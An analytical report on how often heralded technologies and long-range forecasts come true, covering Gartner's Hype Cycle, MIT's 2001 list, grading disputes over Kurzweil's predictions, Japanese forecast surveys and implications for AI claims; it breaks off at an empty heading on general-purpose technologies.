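Gartner, a firm that advises businesses on technology, has published its Hype Cycle since 1995, a curve on which it places dozens of technologies each year. A new technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs more gently to a "plateau of productivity", where its use becomes mainstream. Gartner writes that an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the cycle, though some fall off along the way.

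The same firm places many of the same technologies on the Hype Cycle year after year, so a scorer can follow them along the curve and see which ones disappear. This gives it a great advantage over MIT's list for scoring, although it isn't a list of winners in the same way.

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's hype cycle charts after searching for a retrospective and finding nothing useful. His firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well." His *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) begins with the 1995 chart. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, had since become so common that nobody remarked on it. Emergent computing had vanished from public view. Speech recognition had looked almost finished in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

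The Economist extended Mullany's work with its own calculations in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Six in ten of those that reach the despondency stage don't recover.

The first figure, 20%, covers only technologies that complete the whole cycle, and many others come into wide use without a crash. The Economist's own examples are cloud computing, solar power and social media. Together, the two estimates set rough limits on the share that reach wide use. Suppose Gartner lists 100 technologies and 20 of them complete the cycle. If only four in ten recover from the trough, about 50 must have fallen into it, and 30 of those never came back. The other 50 avoided the trough. Some went straight into wide use, and others faded without becoming popular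 enough to disappoint. The share that reached wide use is therefore between 20%, if all of those 50 faded, and 70%, if none did.

These limits assume that both estimates cover the same technologies and that rising again means reaching wide use. They also depend on the accuracy of Gartner's placements. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that the data are based on "vibes", which makes it hard to say anything definitive.

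Some of the six in ten may also still recover. AI had a burst of excitement in the 1960s, then slumped in the 1970s and 1990s. The Economist notes that research interest was declining as late as 2020, so anyone assessing AI that year could have counted it as a failure. The article, written in August 2024, reported that only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, and warned that AI might not recover from its latest dip. By November 2026, Technologies.org was describing coding tools as one of the year's biggest commercial AI stories.

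### The 2001 list on the ladder of outcomes

MIT's first list is old enough that most of its technologies have had a fair chance to transform society. The table gives this report's judgment of the highest rung each of the ten had reached by 2026, and notes whether it was already on sale in some form when the editors chose it.

| Technology | Highest rung by 2026 | Reason | On sale by early 2001? |
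|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining | Society changed | Companies use it to choose the adverts, posts and offers that billions of people see | Yes, as business software |
| Natural language processing | Wide use | Chatbots, translation and search depend on it | Yes, in grammar checkers |
| Biometrics | Wide use | People unlock phones with a face or fingerprint | Yes, in police fingerprint systems |
| Digital rights management | Wide use | Film services and e-book shops use it to prevent copying | Yes, for music and e-books |
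| Microfluidics | Wide use | Laboratories routinely analyse DNA and single cells on chips with tiny channels | Yes, in a laboratory instrument from 1999 |
| Flexible transistors | Practical use | Foldable phones contain them, but most phones don't fold | No |
| Microphotonics | Practical use | Optical chips link computers in data centres, but electronics still does the computing | Hardly |
| Untangling code | Practical use | Programming tools include the method, but few programmers use it directly | Only as free research software |
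| Brain-machine interfaces | Demonstrated | Paralysed people have controlled cursors and robotic arms, mostly in trials | No |
| Robot design | Demonstrated | Researchers have had computers evolve robots' bodies and print them, but factories don't work this way | No |

All ten reached the lowest rung, unsurprisingly, since the editors built the list around researchers who mostly had something working. Eight reached practical use, five reached wide use and one changed society. The success rate for this single list is therefore 100%, 80%, 50% or 10%, depending on which rung counts as success.

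Several of these grades could reasonably be different. "Untangling code" meant aspect-oriented programming, in which a programmer writes a rule such as "record every payment" once instead of repeating it throughout a program. It might deserve a higher grade, because a popular Java framework uses the method internally, so many programmers rely on it without writing such rules themselves. Natural language processing might deserve a lower grade. The research the magazine featured came from Microsoft and relied on grammars and dictionaries, whereas today's chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text. A strict scorer might say that the featured technology led only to the grammar checker and that a different one produced the chatbots.

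The next table shows how much such decisions change the result. The strict version requires the particular approach that the magazine featured and counts a technology as widely used only if the general public uses it. The generous version accepts any close descendant and also counts routine use by specialists.

| Rung | Strict | Main grading | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 10 | 10 | 10 |
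| In practical use | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| In wide use | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Society changed | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The strict version keeps only data mining, biometrics and digital rights management in wide use. It moves flexible transistors down to "demonstrated" because the cheap material IBM was working on never became a product. The generous version moves brain-machine interfaces up to practical use. It also counts optical chips, the hidden use of aspect-oriented programming, and the many ordinary phone screens built on bendable plastic.

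Placement on the top rung is the least certain. Data mining gets there because targeted advertising pays for much of what people read and watch online, and automated selection determines much of what they see. But the web, cheap storage and the smartphone also contributed to that change, so a strict scorer could exclude data mining. A more generous scorer could add natural language processing, and also biometrics because of Aadhaar, which MIT Technology Review calls India's "pervasive biometric identity system". Aadhaar has changed how the Indian state deals with its citizens, but face recognition, the form of biometrics that the magazine featured in 2001, did not make it possible.

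The last column of the first table shows a clearer pattern. All five technologies that reached wide use were already on sale in some form when the editors picked them. None of the five not yet on sale got beyond practical use in 25 years. If being on sale made no difference, a match this exact would occur only once in 252 tries. Those odds overstate the strength of the evidence, because one grader filled in both columns knowing the outcomes, and ten technologies are a very small sample. But the link makes sense, because a product with paying customers in 2001 had already overcome some of the problems that stop a laboratory technique.

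This also affects how useful the 80% figure for practical use is as a base rate. Five of the eight technologies were already in practical use when the list came out, so the editors could predict only their further growth. Of the five that were still mainly research, three (60%) later reached practical use.

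## How selection and grading change the rate

A forecaster's success rate can depend as much on who chooses and grades the forecasts as on the forecasts themselves. Different graders have put the accuracy of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's technology predictions anywhere from 7% to 94%. Most choices behind such figures push the rate in a known direction, so a reader can often tell whether a published rate is likely too high or too low.

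### Which forecasts people choose to count

People remember forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong and forget the rest. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser notes that believers in long-range forecasting cite a few prescient examples, while skeptics cite a few bad failures. He had relied on impressions himself in an earlier post, *Futurism's Track Record*, where he wrote that futurists were good at judging what was feasible but often expected it too soon. A reader warned that unless he chose predictions systematically, he might end up with those that were right or spectacularly wrong.

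Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of predictions as well as the number of failures. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov named seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil objected that he had made 108. Seven failures would be a rate of 70% if he had made ten predictions, but about 6.5% if he had made 108.

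Counting only successes misleads in the other direction. The software engineer Dan Luu, who graded several well-known futurists in 2022, points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right has 20 successes to advertise, and hardly anyone will look for the other 480 predictions.

Even a complete list of forecasts will have a high success rate if enough of them are safe. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets about the future, which Luu attributes mostly to betting against people who have made rash claims. Winning such bets takes judgment, but his record doesn't show how often people who predict big changes are right. Luu also found that Kurzweil's few correct predictions tended to be cautious, such as that cochlear implants (electronic hearing devices) would be widely used in 2019.

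The rate also depends on how a grader divides a text into predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers grade 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One prediction was that long-distance travellers would use "intelligent roads", and the next was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true, for a success rate of 50%. A grader who treated the pair as a single prediction about intelligent roads would have marked it false.

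Counting each part of a successful prediction separately, but a failed prediction only once, raises the success rate further. Suppose a futurist makes two sets of four claims, and in each set the last three claims depend on the first. If one set comes true and the other doesn't, the success rate is 50%. A grader who counts the successful set as four hits and the failed set as one miss gets 80%.

### Vague wording and rigid rules

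Vague wording raises the rate if the grader is generous. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and people's surroundings. A generous grader could count smartphones and tablets as fulfilling this prediction. IEEE Spectrum points out that people could already buy both in 2005, so on that reading the prediction was true when he made it.

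Even a neutral grader has to guess what other forecasts meant. One 1964 forecast in Mullins's collection was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the forecast came true if playing chess well is enough, but failed if the machine also had to reason about unfamiliar problems.

Mullins recorded how much interpretation each verified forecast needed. About 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot, and only 22% needed none. The 17 forecasts that needed a lot came from five documents, whose success rates ranged from 18% to 41%, compared with 35% overall. Vague documents didn't appear to do better, perhaps because her researchers didn't grade them generously. So vague wording may make a rate less certain without raising it.

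Rigid grading rules can lower the rate. Muehlhauser found that Mullins had treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so she marked the forecast as 13 years off, although it didn't predict when the stations would first have them. A 1978 forecast put employment among working-age Canadian women at 55.2% in 1990. The actual figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but Mullins counted the forecast as a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985.

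The same rule probably also led to the inclusion of some forecasts that were easy to get right. One forecast was that fusion would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000. Such a forecast gives no arrival date, and Mullins gave many of this type a timing error of zero.

### The 326 forecasts that nobody verified

Mullins's success rate of 35% (152 of 435 forecasts) excludes 326 of her 761 assessable forecasts (43%), because her team ran out of time or couldn't find enough reliable information.

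Because of the missing forecasts, the success rate for the whole set under her rules can only be narrowed to between 20% and 63%. It would be 152 out of 761 if all the missing forecasts failed and 478 out of 761 if they all succeeded.

Both extremes are unlikely. The overall rate would reach 50% only if about 70% of the missing forecasts had succeeded, twice the rate among the verified ones. If the missing forecasts had succeeded half as often as the verified ones, the overall rate would be about 27%.

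There is some reason to think the missing forecasts did worse. A technology that arrives leaves evidence such as product launches and news reports, while a researcher who finds none can't tell whether the technology never arrived or the search missed it. But some failures are easy to confirm, such as the permanent Moon base that RAND's panels expected by 1984, and official statistics can show whether a population forecast was right. The true rate is probably a little below 35%, though the data don't rule out a higher one.

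Open Philanthropy has the same problem with the forecasts its staff make when they recommend grants. By March 2022, 1,345 of these forecasts were ready to score, but Open Philanthropy had scored only 743. Staff planned to score many of the others when the grants came up for renewal. If failed projects seldom seek renewal, their forecasts may be scored last, and the early results will look too good.

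### Forecasters who grade themselves

Kurzweil's record is a good test of how much the grader matters, because several people have graded predictions from the same book. In January 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years. By October he had raised the total to 147. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he marked 115 of these entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong.

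| Grader | Predictions | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | True or weakly true | 30% |
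| Luu | 59 for various dates | True as written | 7% |

The first four rows concern one book, so most of the drop from 86% to 30% must come from how each grader divided up the text and graded it. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he marked this as correct because people carried devices in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also marked as correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, although IEEE Spectrum says they were a niche product at the time.

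Kurzweil fairly complains that some critics judged him on a selection of his predictions. One listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out the rest. Volunteers who graded him may also have marked some predictions wrong because they didn't know about the latest products. But for his own score to be right, they would have to have misjudged roughly half the predictions in the book.

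The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points, though neither had an obvious stake in the result. Using outside graders therefore removes one bias but doesn't make the grades objective.

Other futurists also give themselves high marks. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, Hines scores 66% of his own forecasts as correct and another 22% as essentially correct, a total of 88%. He gave Kahn and Wiener's list a total of 74% on the same measure. The forecasts were different, so the gap isn't a clean measure of bias, but it is in the direction one would expect if forecasters grade themselves generously.

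### Luu's 7% and Karnofsky's "fine"

Luu's low score for Kurzweil comes from a survey of Wikipedia's list of futurists. Luu could calculate a rate for only three of them: 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon, 7% for Kurzweil and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. The others' predictions were mostly too vague, too few or too far in the future to score.

In the same year, Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reached a much more favorable conclusion. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade nonfiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them as the "Big Three" of science fiction. They are famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions, so the choice largely avoids survivorship bias (the distortion from studying only people who succeeded).

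Arb collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, searched it for predictions and paid contractors to help grade them. Its report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), describes the writers' record as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky's figures cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate if the ambiguous ones count as misses |
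|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

The last row and the last column are this report's calculations. Karnofsky and Luu both leave out ambiguous cases. Karnofsky also leaves out near misses, which Luu counts as misses. This difference can account for at most seven points of the overall rate. It matters more for small groups of predictions. Asimov's rate for predictions purely about technology is 73% by Karnofsky's method but 48% if the ambiguous cases count as misses.

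Luu and Arb also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Luu doesn't score statements that something "may" happen, because they can't turn out false. The predictions Arb marked as right include a passage saying people "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity, and another containing only questions about computers in professional sport. Luu is right that such items don't belong in the count, since they can raise the rate but not lower it.

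Even for genuine predictions, a strict reading lowers the score a great deal. Luu scored nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004 at 4.5 out of 9, or 50%, as written. Credit for being broadly right would have raised the score to between 7 and 8, or 78% to 89%. The grader and the predictions are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the grading standard.

Cutting Karnofsky's 44% in the same proportion would leave about 25% to 28%. Nine predictions are a weak basis for this adjustment, but the result is still well above Luu's 3% to 10%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the forecasts themselves. For example, Kurzweil expected most things to improve exponentially, and in 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

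Luu's figure for Kaku is also less reliable than it looks, because it covers only the part of Kaku's 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, from the start to somewhere in the middle. Luu gave one prediction half credit and says that full credit would have raised the rate from 3% to 6%. Those figures imply about 17 predictions, so one more success would have raised the rate from 3% to about 9%.

Arb's results have a different weakness, which is that most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb usually filled in the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions, so Karnofsky's 44% is closer to the share that came true eventually than to the share that came true on time. Writers could also get a prediction right by making two that contradicted each other. Heinlein, for example, predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have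 conquered it.

Arb tried to account for easy predictions by rating each one's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). The three writers were right on 25 (40%) of the 62 predictions rated 4 or 5, which suggests that easy predictions aren't responsible for the overall rate. But the raters worked decades later and knew how things had turned out, which makes it hard to judge how surprising a forecast once was. Results also varied widely between the writers. Clarke got 58% of his difficult predictions right, Asimov got 48%, and Heinlein got one out of 17.

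Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about a later test of Kurzweil, in which volunteers graded 105 of his predictions for 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52% of the grades were "false", but Luu objects to pooling grades when each volunteer could skip predictions. Luu averages the grades for each prediction, from 1 for true to 5 for false, and finds that only three of the 105 round to "true". But averaging can hide near-agreement, since a prediction that 26 of 30 graders mark true and four mark false averages 1.53, just too high to round to "true". By the same method, only 32 predictions, or 30%, round to "false".

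Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for calling a record "fine", and he has an interest in the answer because he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. But he published the full set of predictions, and Arb offered critics $5 for each cell of its spreadsheet they got it to change. His figures are good evidence that thoughtful people can often see roughly where technology is heading. Luu's standard is more appropriate for someone relying on a particular product arriving by a particular year.

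### Whether old forecasts say much about careful ones

Karnofsky thinks forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than the science-fiction writers' predictions, because the people making them state probabilities and have spent thousands of hours on the evidence. Muehlhauser goes further in doubting that we can learn much about such forecasts from past long-range ones.

One of his reasons is that the old forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so, as with Kahn and Wiener, it is hard to tell how overconfident they were. Words are a poor substitute for probabilities. In 1961 the American military told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had a "fair chance" of success, and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

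Muehlhauser also sees no good way to measure how hard the forecasts were, since researchers seldom have other people's forecasts from the time to compare them with. He doesn't find Mullins's blind guesser convincing. Many forecasters had little reason to be accurate, because nobody had a definite plan to check their work. Even when one method scores better than another, the difference may come from the questions or the people who used the method.

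The best evidence on careful forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts for probabilities on precisely worded questions about politics and economics. By his measure, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one to two years ahead and 16 points for longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead. Accuracy was only slightly lower for the longer forecasts, but few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published these results in 2005, and the questions weren't about new technologies.

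Luu doubts that stating probabilities helps unless they come from a real understanding of the subject. Luu's example is a model cited by Karnofsky, in which the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much more computing a dollar buys in future. If that input is a guess, the final percentage is partly a guess too, however careful the rest of the model is.

Muehlhauser's objections make the old rates a less certain guide to careful forecasts, but they aren't evidence that careful forecasts do better. Until more careful forecasts reach their target dates, the old record remains the closest comparison available.

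### What a better count would need

A better count would start with a list of predictions fixed before the outcomes were known. The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses such a list in *predictions scorecard*. He drew it up on 1 January 2018, and most entries give a date by which something will happen, or before which it won't. However, Brooks grades the list himself, so the grading isn't independent. For older forecasts, researchers can at least choose their sources and rules before they start grading. Mullins's study set these out in a public plan, although the final set of documents differed slightly from it.

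Each entry should also specify which rung of the ladder the technology has to reach. Where precise wording is impossible, the forecaster can name judges in advance. The forecasting site Metaculus did this when it asked whether two groups would produce convincing evidence of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named judges would decide, and a panel of three physicists would settle any disagreement.

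The graders should have no stake in the result, and there should be enough of them to measure how much they disagree. A language model could make grading cheaper and apply one set of rules to thousands of old forecasts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. It found ten of the 14 predictions Arb had identified and gave seven of those ten the same grade as Arb. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, so this agreement is not an independent check.

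## Which kinds of technology arrived and why others did not

Forecasts about computing and communication have come true more often than forecasts about other technologies. Three American studies found this, and Japan's surveys show it too if only fully realised forecasts are counted. Japan's assessors also recorded why forecasts failed, and the usual reasons differ by field.

### The lead of information technology

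In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication came true, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which include defence, aerospace, materials, health and transport. Each field has only about eleven forecasts on average, so a gap of 30 percentage points may amount to just three or four forecasts.

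Kott and Perconti found the same split among the military forecasts for 2020, with more forecasts in each group. The 38 forecasts about information technology scored 0.87 on average, and the 43 about physical technology scored 0.65.

| Category | Group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | Information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Information | 0.94 |
| Command and control | Information | 0.81 |
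| Weapons against targets out of sight | Physical | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | Physical | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | Physical | 0.50 |

Thirty-six of the information statements (95%) were at least half true, compared with 30 of the physical ones (70%). If the two kinds of technology were equally easy to forecast, a gap this large would turn up by chance less than once in 200 tries. Counting only statements that were more than half true narrows the gap to 84% against 63%, which would turn up by chance about once in 29 tries.

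The boundary between information and physical technology is blurred. Weapons against targets out of sight did best of the physical categories, but most of the twelve forecasts in that category, such as one for a precision-guided mortar round, concern guidance, sensors or networks. The worst category includes lasers, electromagnetic guns and radio-frequency weapons, which depend on delivering large amounts of energy. The true gap between information and physical technology may therefore be wider than the gap between their averages.

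Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines were more accurate than others, though their data did not explain why. This evidence is weaker, because only a forecast's method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in their study.

### How partial credit changes the ranking in Japan

In Japan the order of the fields depends on whether one counts partial realisations. The table uses NISTEP's 2009 grades. The first figure in each pair is the percentage of topics fully realised, and the second is the percentage realised at least in part.

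| Survey | Information and communication | Energy | Transport | Environment | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 44 / 76 | – | – | – | 35 / 72 |
| 1977 | 48 / 75 | 22 / 31 | 19 / 56 | 21 / 88 | 29 / 69 |
| 1982 | 51 / 79 | 22 / 53 | 20 / 55 | 23 / 93 | 25 / 74 |
| 1987 | Communication 49 / 74, information 37 / 66 | 18 / 42 | 13 / 56 | 3 / 93 | 17 / 69 |
| 1992 | Communication 34 / 67, information 16 / 59 | 27 / 57 | 13 / 62 | 7 / 87 | 10 / 69 |

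The 1971 survey had no separate fields for energy, transport or the environment. In 1982 energy shared a field with minerals and water, and the environment shared one with safety.

Counting only full realisations, information and communication had an above-average rate in every survey and the highest rate of any field in all but 1977, when industrial production was slightly higher at 51%. When partial realisations are included, its lead over the average shrinks to about five points in the early surveys, and by 1992 information technology is ten points below average.

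Energy's realisation rate falls well below the average when partial realisations count, but in 1992 its share of full realisations was second only to communication's. Energy topics tended either to come true as described or to fail completely. In the environment field, by contrast, assessors judged 90% of the 1987 topics partially realised and only 3% fully realised.

The wording of the topics probably explains some of these differences. A panel can easily tell whether a data network connects two countries, but it is likely to give partial credit for a goal such as cleaner rivers. Information technology may therefore lead on full realisations partly because its topics were easier to grade, and the same could be true in the American studies.

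Wording can't explain everything, though. Yokoo reports that topics the experts rated as unimportant were generally less likely to come true, presumably because fewer people worked on them, but that some in information technology came true anyway. Computing may have become so cheap that even low-priority ideas got built.

### Falling costs and rising capability

Albright's explanation for the 80% is that by 1967 computing and communication technology had been getting more capable and cheaper for long enough that forecasters could see the trend. The best-known example is Moore's Law, the 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Albright adds that such a trend sustains itself, because lower costs make it cheaper to innovate, so more people can experiment and contribute, and their work lowers costs again.

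When costs fall quickly, mistakes also have less effect on a forecast's timing. Suppose a forecaster expects a product to sell once computing costs a thousandth of what it does today. If the cost halves every two years, that takes 20 years. If the product turns out to need computing ten times cheaper than that, it arrives less than seven years later than forecast. In a field where costs fall by 3% a year, the same tenfold error delays the product by about 76 years.

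Albright advises forecasters to look for trends like this one, but it is hard to know which trends will last. Writing about Kahn and Wiener's book, the economist John Kay points out that new materials, transport and drugs had also been advancing quickly by the 1960s. A forecaster who assumed that every field would continue at the same pace would have expected too little in electronics and far too much in the others. The electronics trend proved to be the reliable one, but that was harder to see in 1967, when aircraft had been getting faster for sixty years.

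Even a trend that lasts may not help with the forecasts people care about. Luu notes that Kurzweil based his predictions on continued exponential progress. Computing did keep progressing exponentially, but chip prices don't determine whether people will want products such as computers in jewellery. Even Kurzweil's more lenient outside graders passed fewer than half of his predictions.

### The case of solar power

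Solar power is a hard test for Albright's explanation, because an analysis of its past progress led to the wrong prediction. *Technology S-curves in renewable energy alternatives* (Schilling and Esmundo, 2009) plotted the performance of energy technologies against the money invested in them. Such plots usually form an S, with improvement slow at first, then fast, then slow again. A technology about to enter the steep part is a good investment.

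*Looking Forward from the Past*, a 2025 essay published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes an earlier analysis of energy technologies. Its author, Jeffrey Winters, edited the society's magazine. In the analysis, wind and geothermal power seemed to offer the best returns, and fossil fuels looked like a dead end. Solar panels had improved so slowly over forty years that the analysis gave no reason to hope for a breakthrough, but by 2025 they provided the cheapest electricity almost everywhere.

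Investors made the same mistake. In 2008 Winters visited a new factory in Las Vegas where Ausra made mirrors that concentrate sunlight to produce heat. The business looked safe because steel and glass were cheap and solar panels were expensive. Panels then became so cheap that, by one account Winters saw, some farmers use them as fencing. A French nuclear company bought Ausra and had closed it by 2014.

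Solar power is consistent with Albright's advice, because the cost of panels had long been falling. Since the 1970s, their price had dropped by roughly a fifth each time cumulative production doubled. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in production cuts the price by about 77%. The world's installed solar capacity grew roughly a hundredfold between 2009 and 2024, and prices fell by even more than that rate implies. A forecaster in 2009 therefore had grounds for optimism from comparing price with production, but not from comparing performance with investment, and Albright's advice doesn't settle which comparison to use.

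Solar panels also differ from most other energy technologies in how companies make them. Huenteler's *Technology Life Cycles in the Energy Sector* examined patents on solar and wind power from 1963 to 2009. Solar followed the usual pattern for mass-produced goods, in which inventors first improve the product and later concentrate on the manufacturing process. In this respect, a solar panel is more like a computer chip than like a nuclear power station, which engineers build one at a time. Energy may be too broad a category to support many conclusions about any particular technology in it.

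Even for solar power, simply extending a curve is risky. In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues used past data to test several ways of predicting the growth of wind and solar power. Year-on-year trends and fitted S-curves both did worse than their own method, which identifies the phase of growth a country has reached.

Experts in Japan's 1977 survey expected solar cells with an efficiency above 20%, at a thousandth of the then-current price or less, by 1995. This forecast still counted as unrealised in 2009, the year of Schilling and Esmundo's analysis. Panels became that efficient and that cheap around 2020, about 25 years late.

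### Why other forecasts failed

In 2009 the Japanese panels gave reasons why each topic that should have come true by then hadn't. They sorted the reasons into five categories, which the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) used again in its 2022 reassessment.

| Reason | Example from the surveys | Forecast date | Where the reason was common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | An HIV vaccine | 2003 | Medicine, life science, materials |
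| Cost | Profitable mining of deep-sea minerals | 2006 | Energy, transport, construction, oceans |
| Social obstacles | Disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste | 2009 | The first two surveys, which had more topics about society |
| A rival technology | An international ISDN network | 2004 | Communication and electronics |
| Low need | Electronic newspapers sent by broadcast signal | 2001 | Leisure and forestry in the 1977 survey |

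Technical difficulty was the most common reason topics went unrealised, and its share grew with each survey. Of the thirteen unrealised topics Yokoo lists from among the most important in the 1992 survey, eight failed at least partly because of technical difficulty. In medicine and health care it accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures. People wanted an HIV vaccine and a drug that stops cancer from spreading, and had no better alternative to either, but researchers couldn't make them work.

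In the 1987 survey, cost mattered about as much as technical difficulty in energy and in mineral and water resources. For example, engineers knew how to generate electricity from gasified coal, but assessors judged in 2009 that it was still too expensive for practical use. Social obstacles can also stop a technology that already works. In 1992, experts expected organ transplants in Japan to approach European and American levels by 2001. The forecast failed even though surgeons elsewhere were already performing these operations, and the assessors gave a social problem as the reason.

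When a forecast about communication technology fails, the failure is often less serious for the people who wanted the technology, because something else meets their need. The world got its international data network without ISDN, and drivers got satellite navigation instead of the fibre-optic gyrocompass that the 1992 survey predicted for cars. Both forecasts still count as failures under a strict count. When a medical forecast fails for technical reasons, patients usually still lack the treatment.

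Technical problems in information technology have also tended to be temporary. Two of Yokoo's thirteen failures were storage devices that write more than a gigabyte per second and coherent communication, a more sensitive way of sending data over long optical fibres. In 2009, the panels blamed technical difficulty for both. Within about a decade, ordinary computers contained such storage devices and telephone companies used coherent communication in their main networks.

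The panels' reasons are judgments made at one time, and the categories overlap. The panels attributed the failure of broadcast newspapers to "low need", but many people now read newspapers on screens, so competition from the internet seems a better explanation. The 1977 survey also forecast that people would program computers by voice, and the panels again blamed low need when this failed. Programmers can now dictate instructions to AI coding tools, which suggests that the need was there once the technology was good enough.

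### What the pattern suggests about AI

AI is an information technology, so claims about what it will do on a computer belong with the forecasts that did best. It also has measured trends of the kind Albright recommends, including the decades-long fall in the cost of computing and AI systems' scores on standard tests over time. On Albright's figures, a reader might start from a success rate of about 80% for such claims, rather than the 45% for the whole list. Kurzweil's record is a reason to start lower for claims about how people will use AI, since test scores don't measure that.

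Many of the largest claims for AI are about what it will do in other fields, such as curing diseases, building robots that do physical work and providing abundant energy. Forecasts in those fields have a worse record. In the 1992 survey, only 2% of health topics and 1% of production topics had come fully true by 2009. The findings of Fye and colleagues suggest that robots are a partial exception, but a forecast about robotics could refer to anything from a factory arm to a household servant.

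If a claim needs one advance in software and another in a different field, with success rates of 80% and 50%, the chance of both happening would be 40% if the two were independent. But they are not independent if AI speeds up research in the other field, as many of the people making these claims expect.

Judging by past failures, AI may help most in medicine, where the main obstacle was technical and better research tools may overcome it, although new drugs would still need trials in patients. In energy and transport, cost was a bigger obstacle. A better reactor design does little to reduce the price of concrete or make a town more willing to accept nuclear waste, but AI could still help if it made construction or manufacturing cheaper.

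Life science offers evidence for both views. In 1992 the experts expected 46 of its topics to come true in 2010 or later, and 29 of them had already done so at least in part by 2009, compared with 2 of 20 such topics in energy. But only two of the 29 life science topics had fully come true. One was the sequencing of the human genome, which the experts expected in 2010 and scientists essentially completed in 2003, using automated machines and a great deal of computing. In the same survey, the experts expected doctors to have a way of preventing the spread of cancer by 2007, but doctors still had none in 2009.

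## How few arrivals changed society

By 2000, about 45 of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations had arrived, but only a handful of the technologies heralded since 1960 have changed society. The number depends on how large a change counts. Many heralded technologies sell well or are part of daily life. Perhaps four became general-purpose technologies, as electricity did, and by 2026 none had changed society as much as the industrial revolution did.

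### Large markets and daily use

The lowest of these thresholds is a large market. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk looked up the sales of the 40 technologies that MIT Technology Review had picked from 2001 to 2005, mostly using figures for 2015. He left out seven, such as "mechatronics", because they were too broad or vague for him to find market data. Four of the other 33 (12%) had sales above $10 billion a year: data mining, biometrics, distributed storage and power grid control.

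The result depends on the cut-off. At $1 billion, 12 of the 33 (36%) would pass, and at $100 billion only data mining would. Funk also matched names to markets fairly generously, counting all of "big data" as data mining and all "smart grids" as power grid control.

High sales don't show that people live differently. A smart grid can earn its makers billions while households get the same electricity as before. Wide daily use is better evidence of a change in society, but even a technology people use every day can change little. The economic historian Alexander Field gives the felt-tipped pen as an example of an invention with many uses that was only slightly better than what people already had.

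### General-purpose technologies

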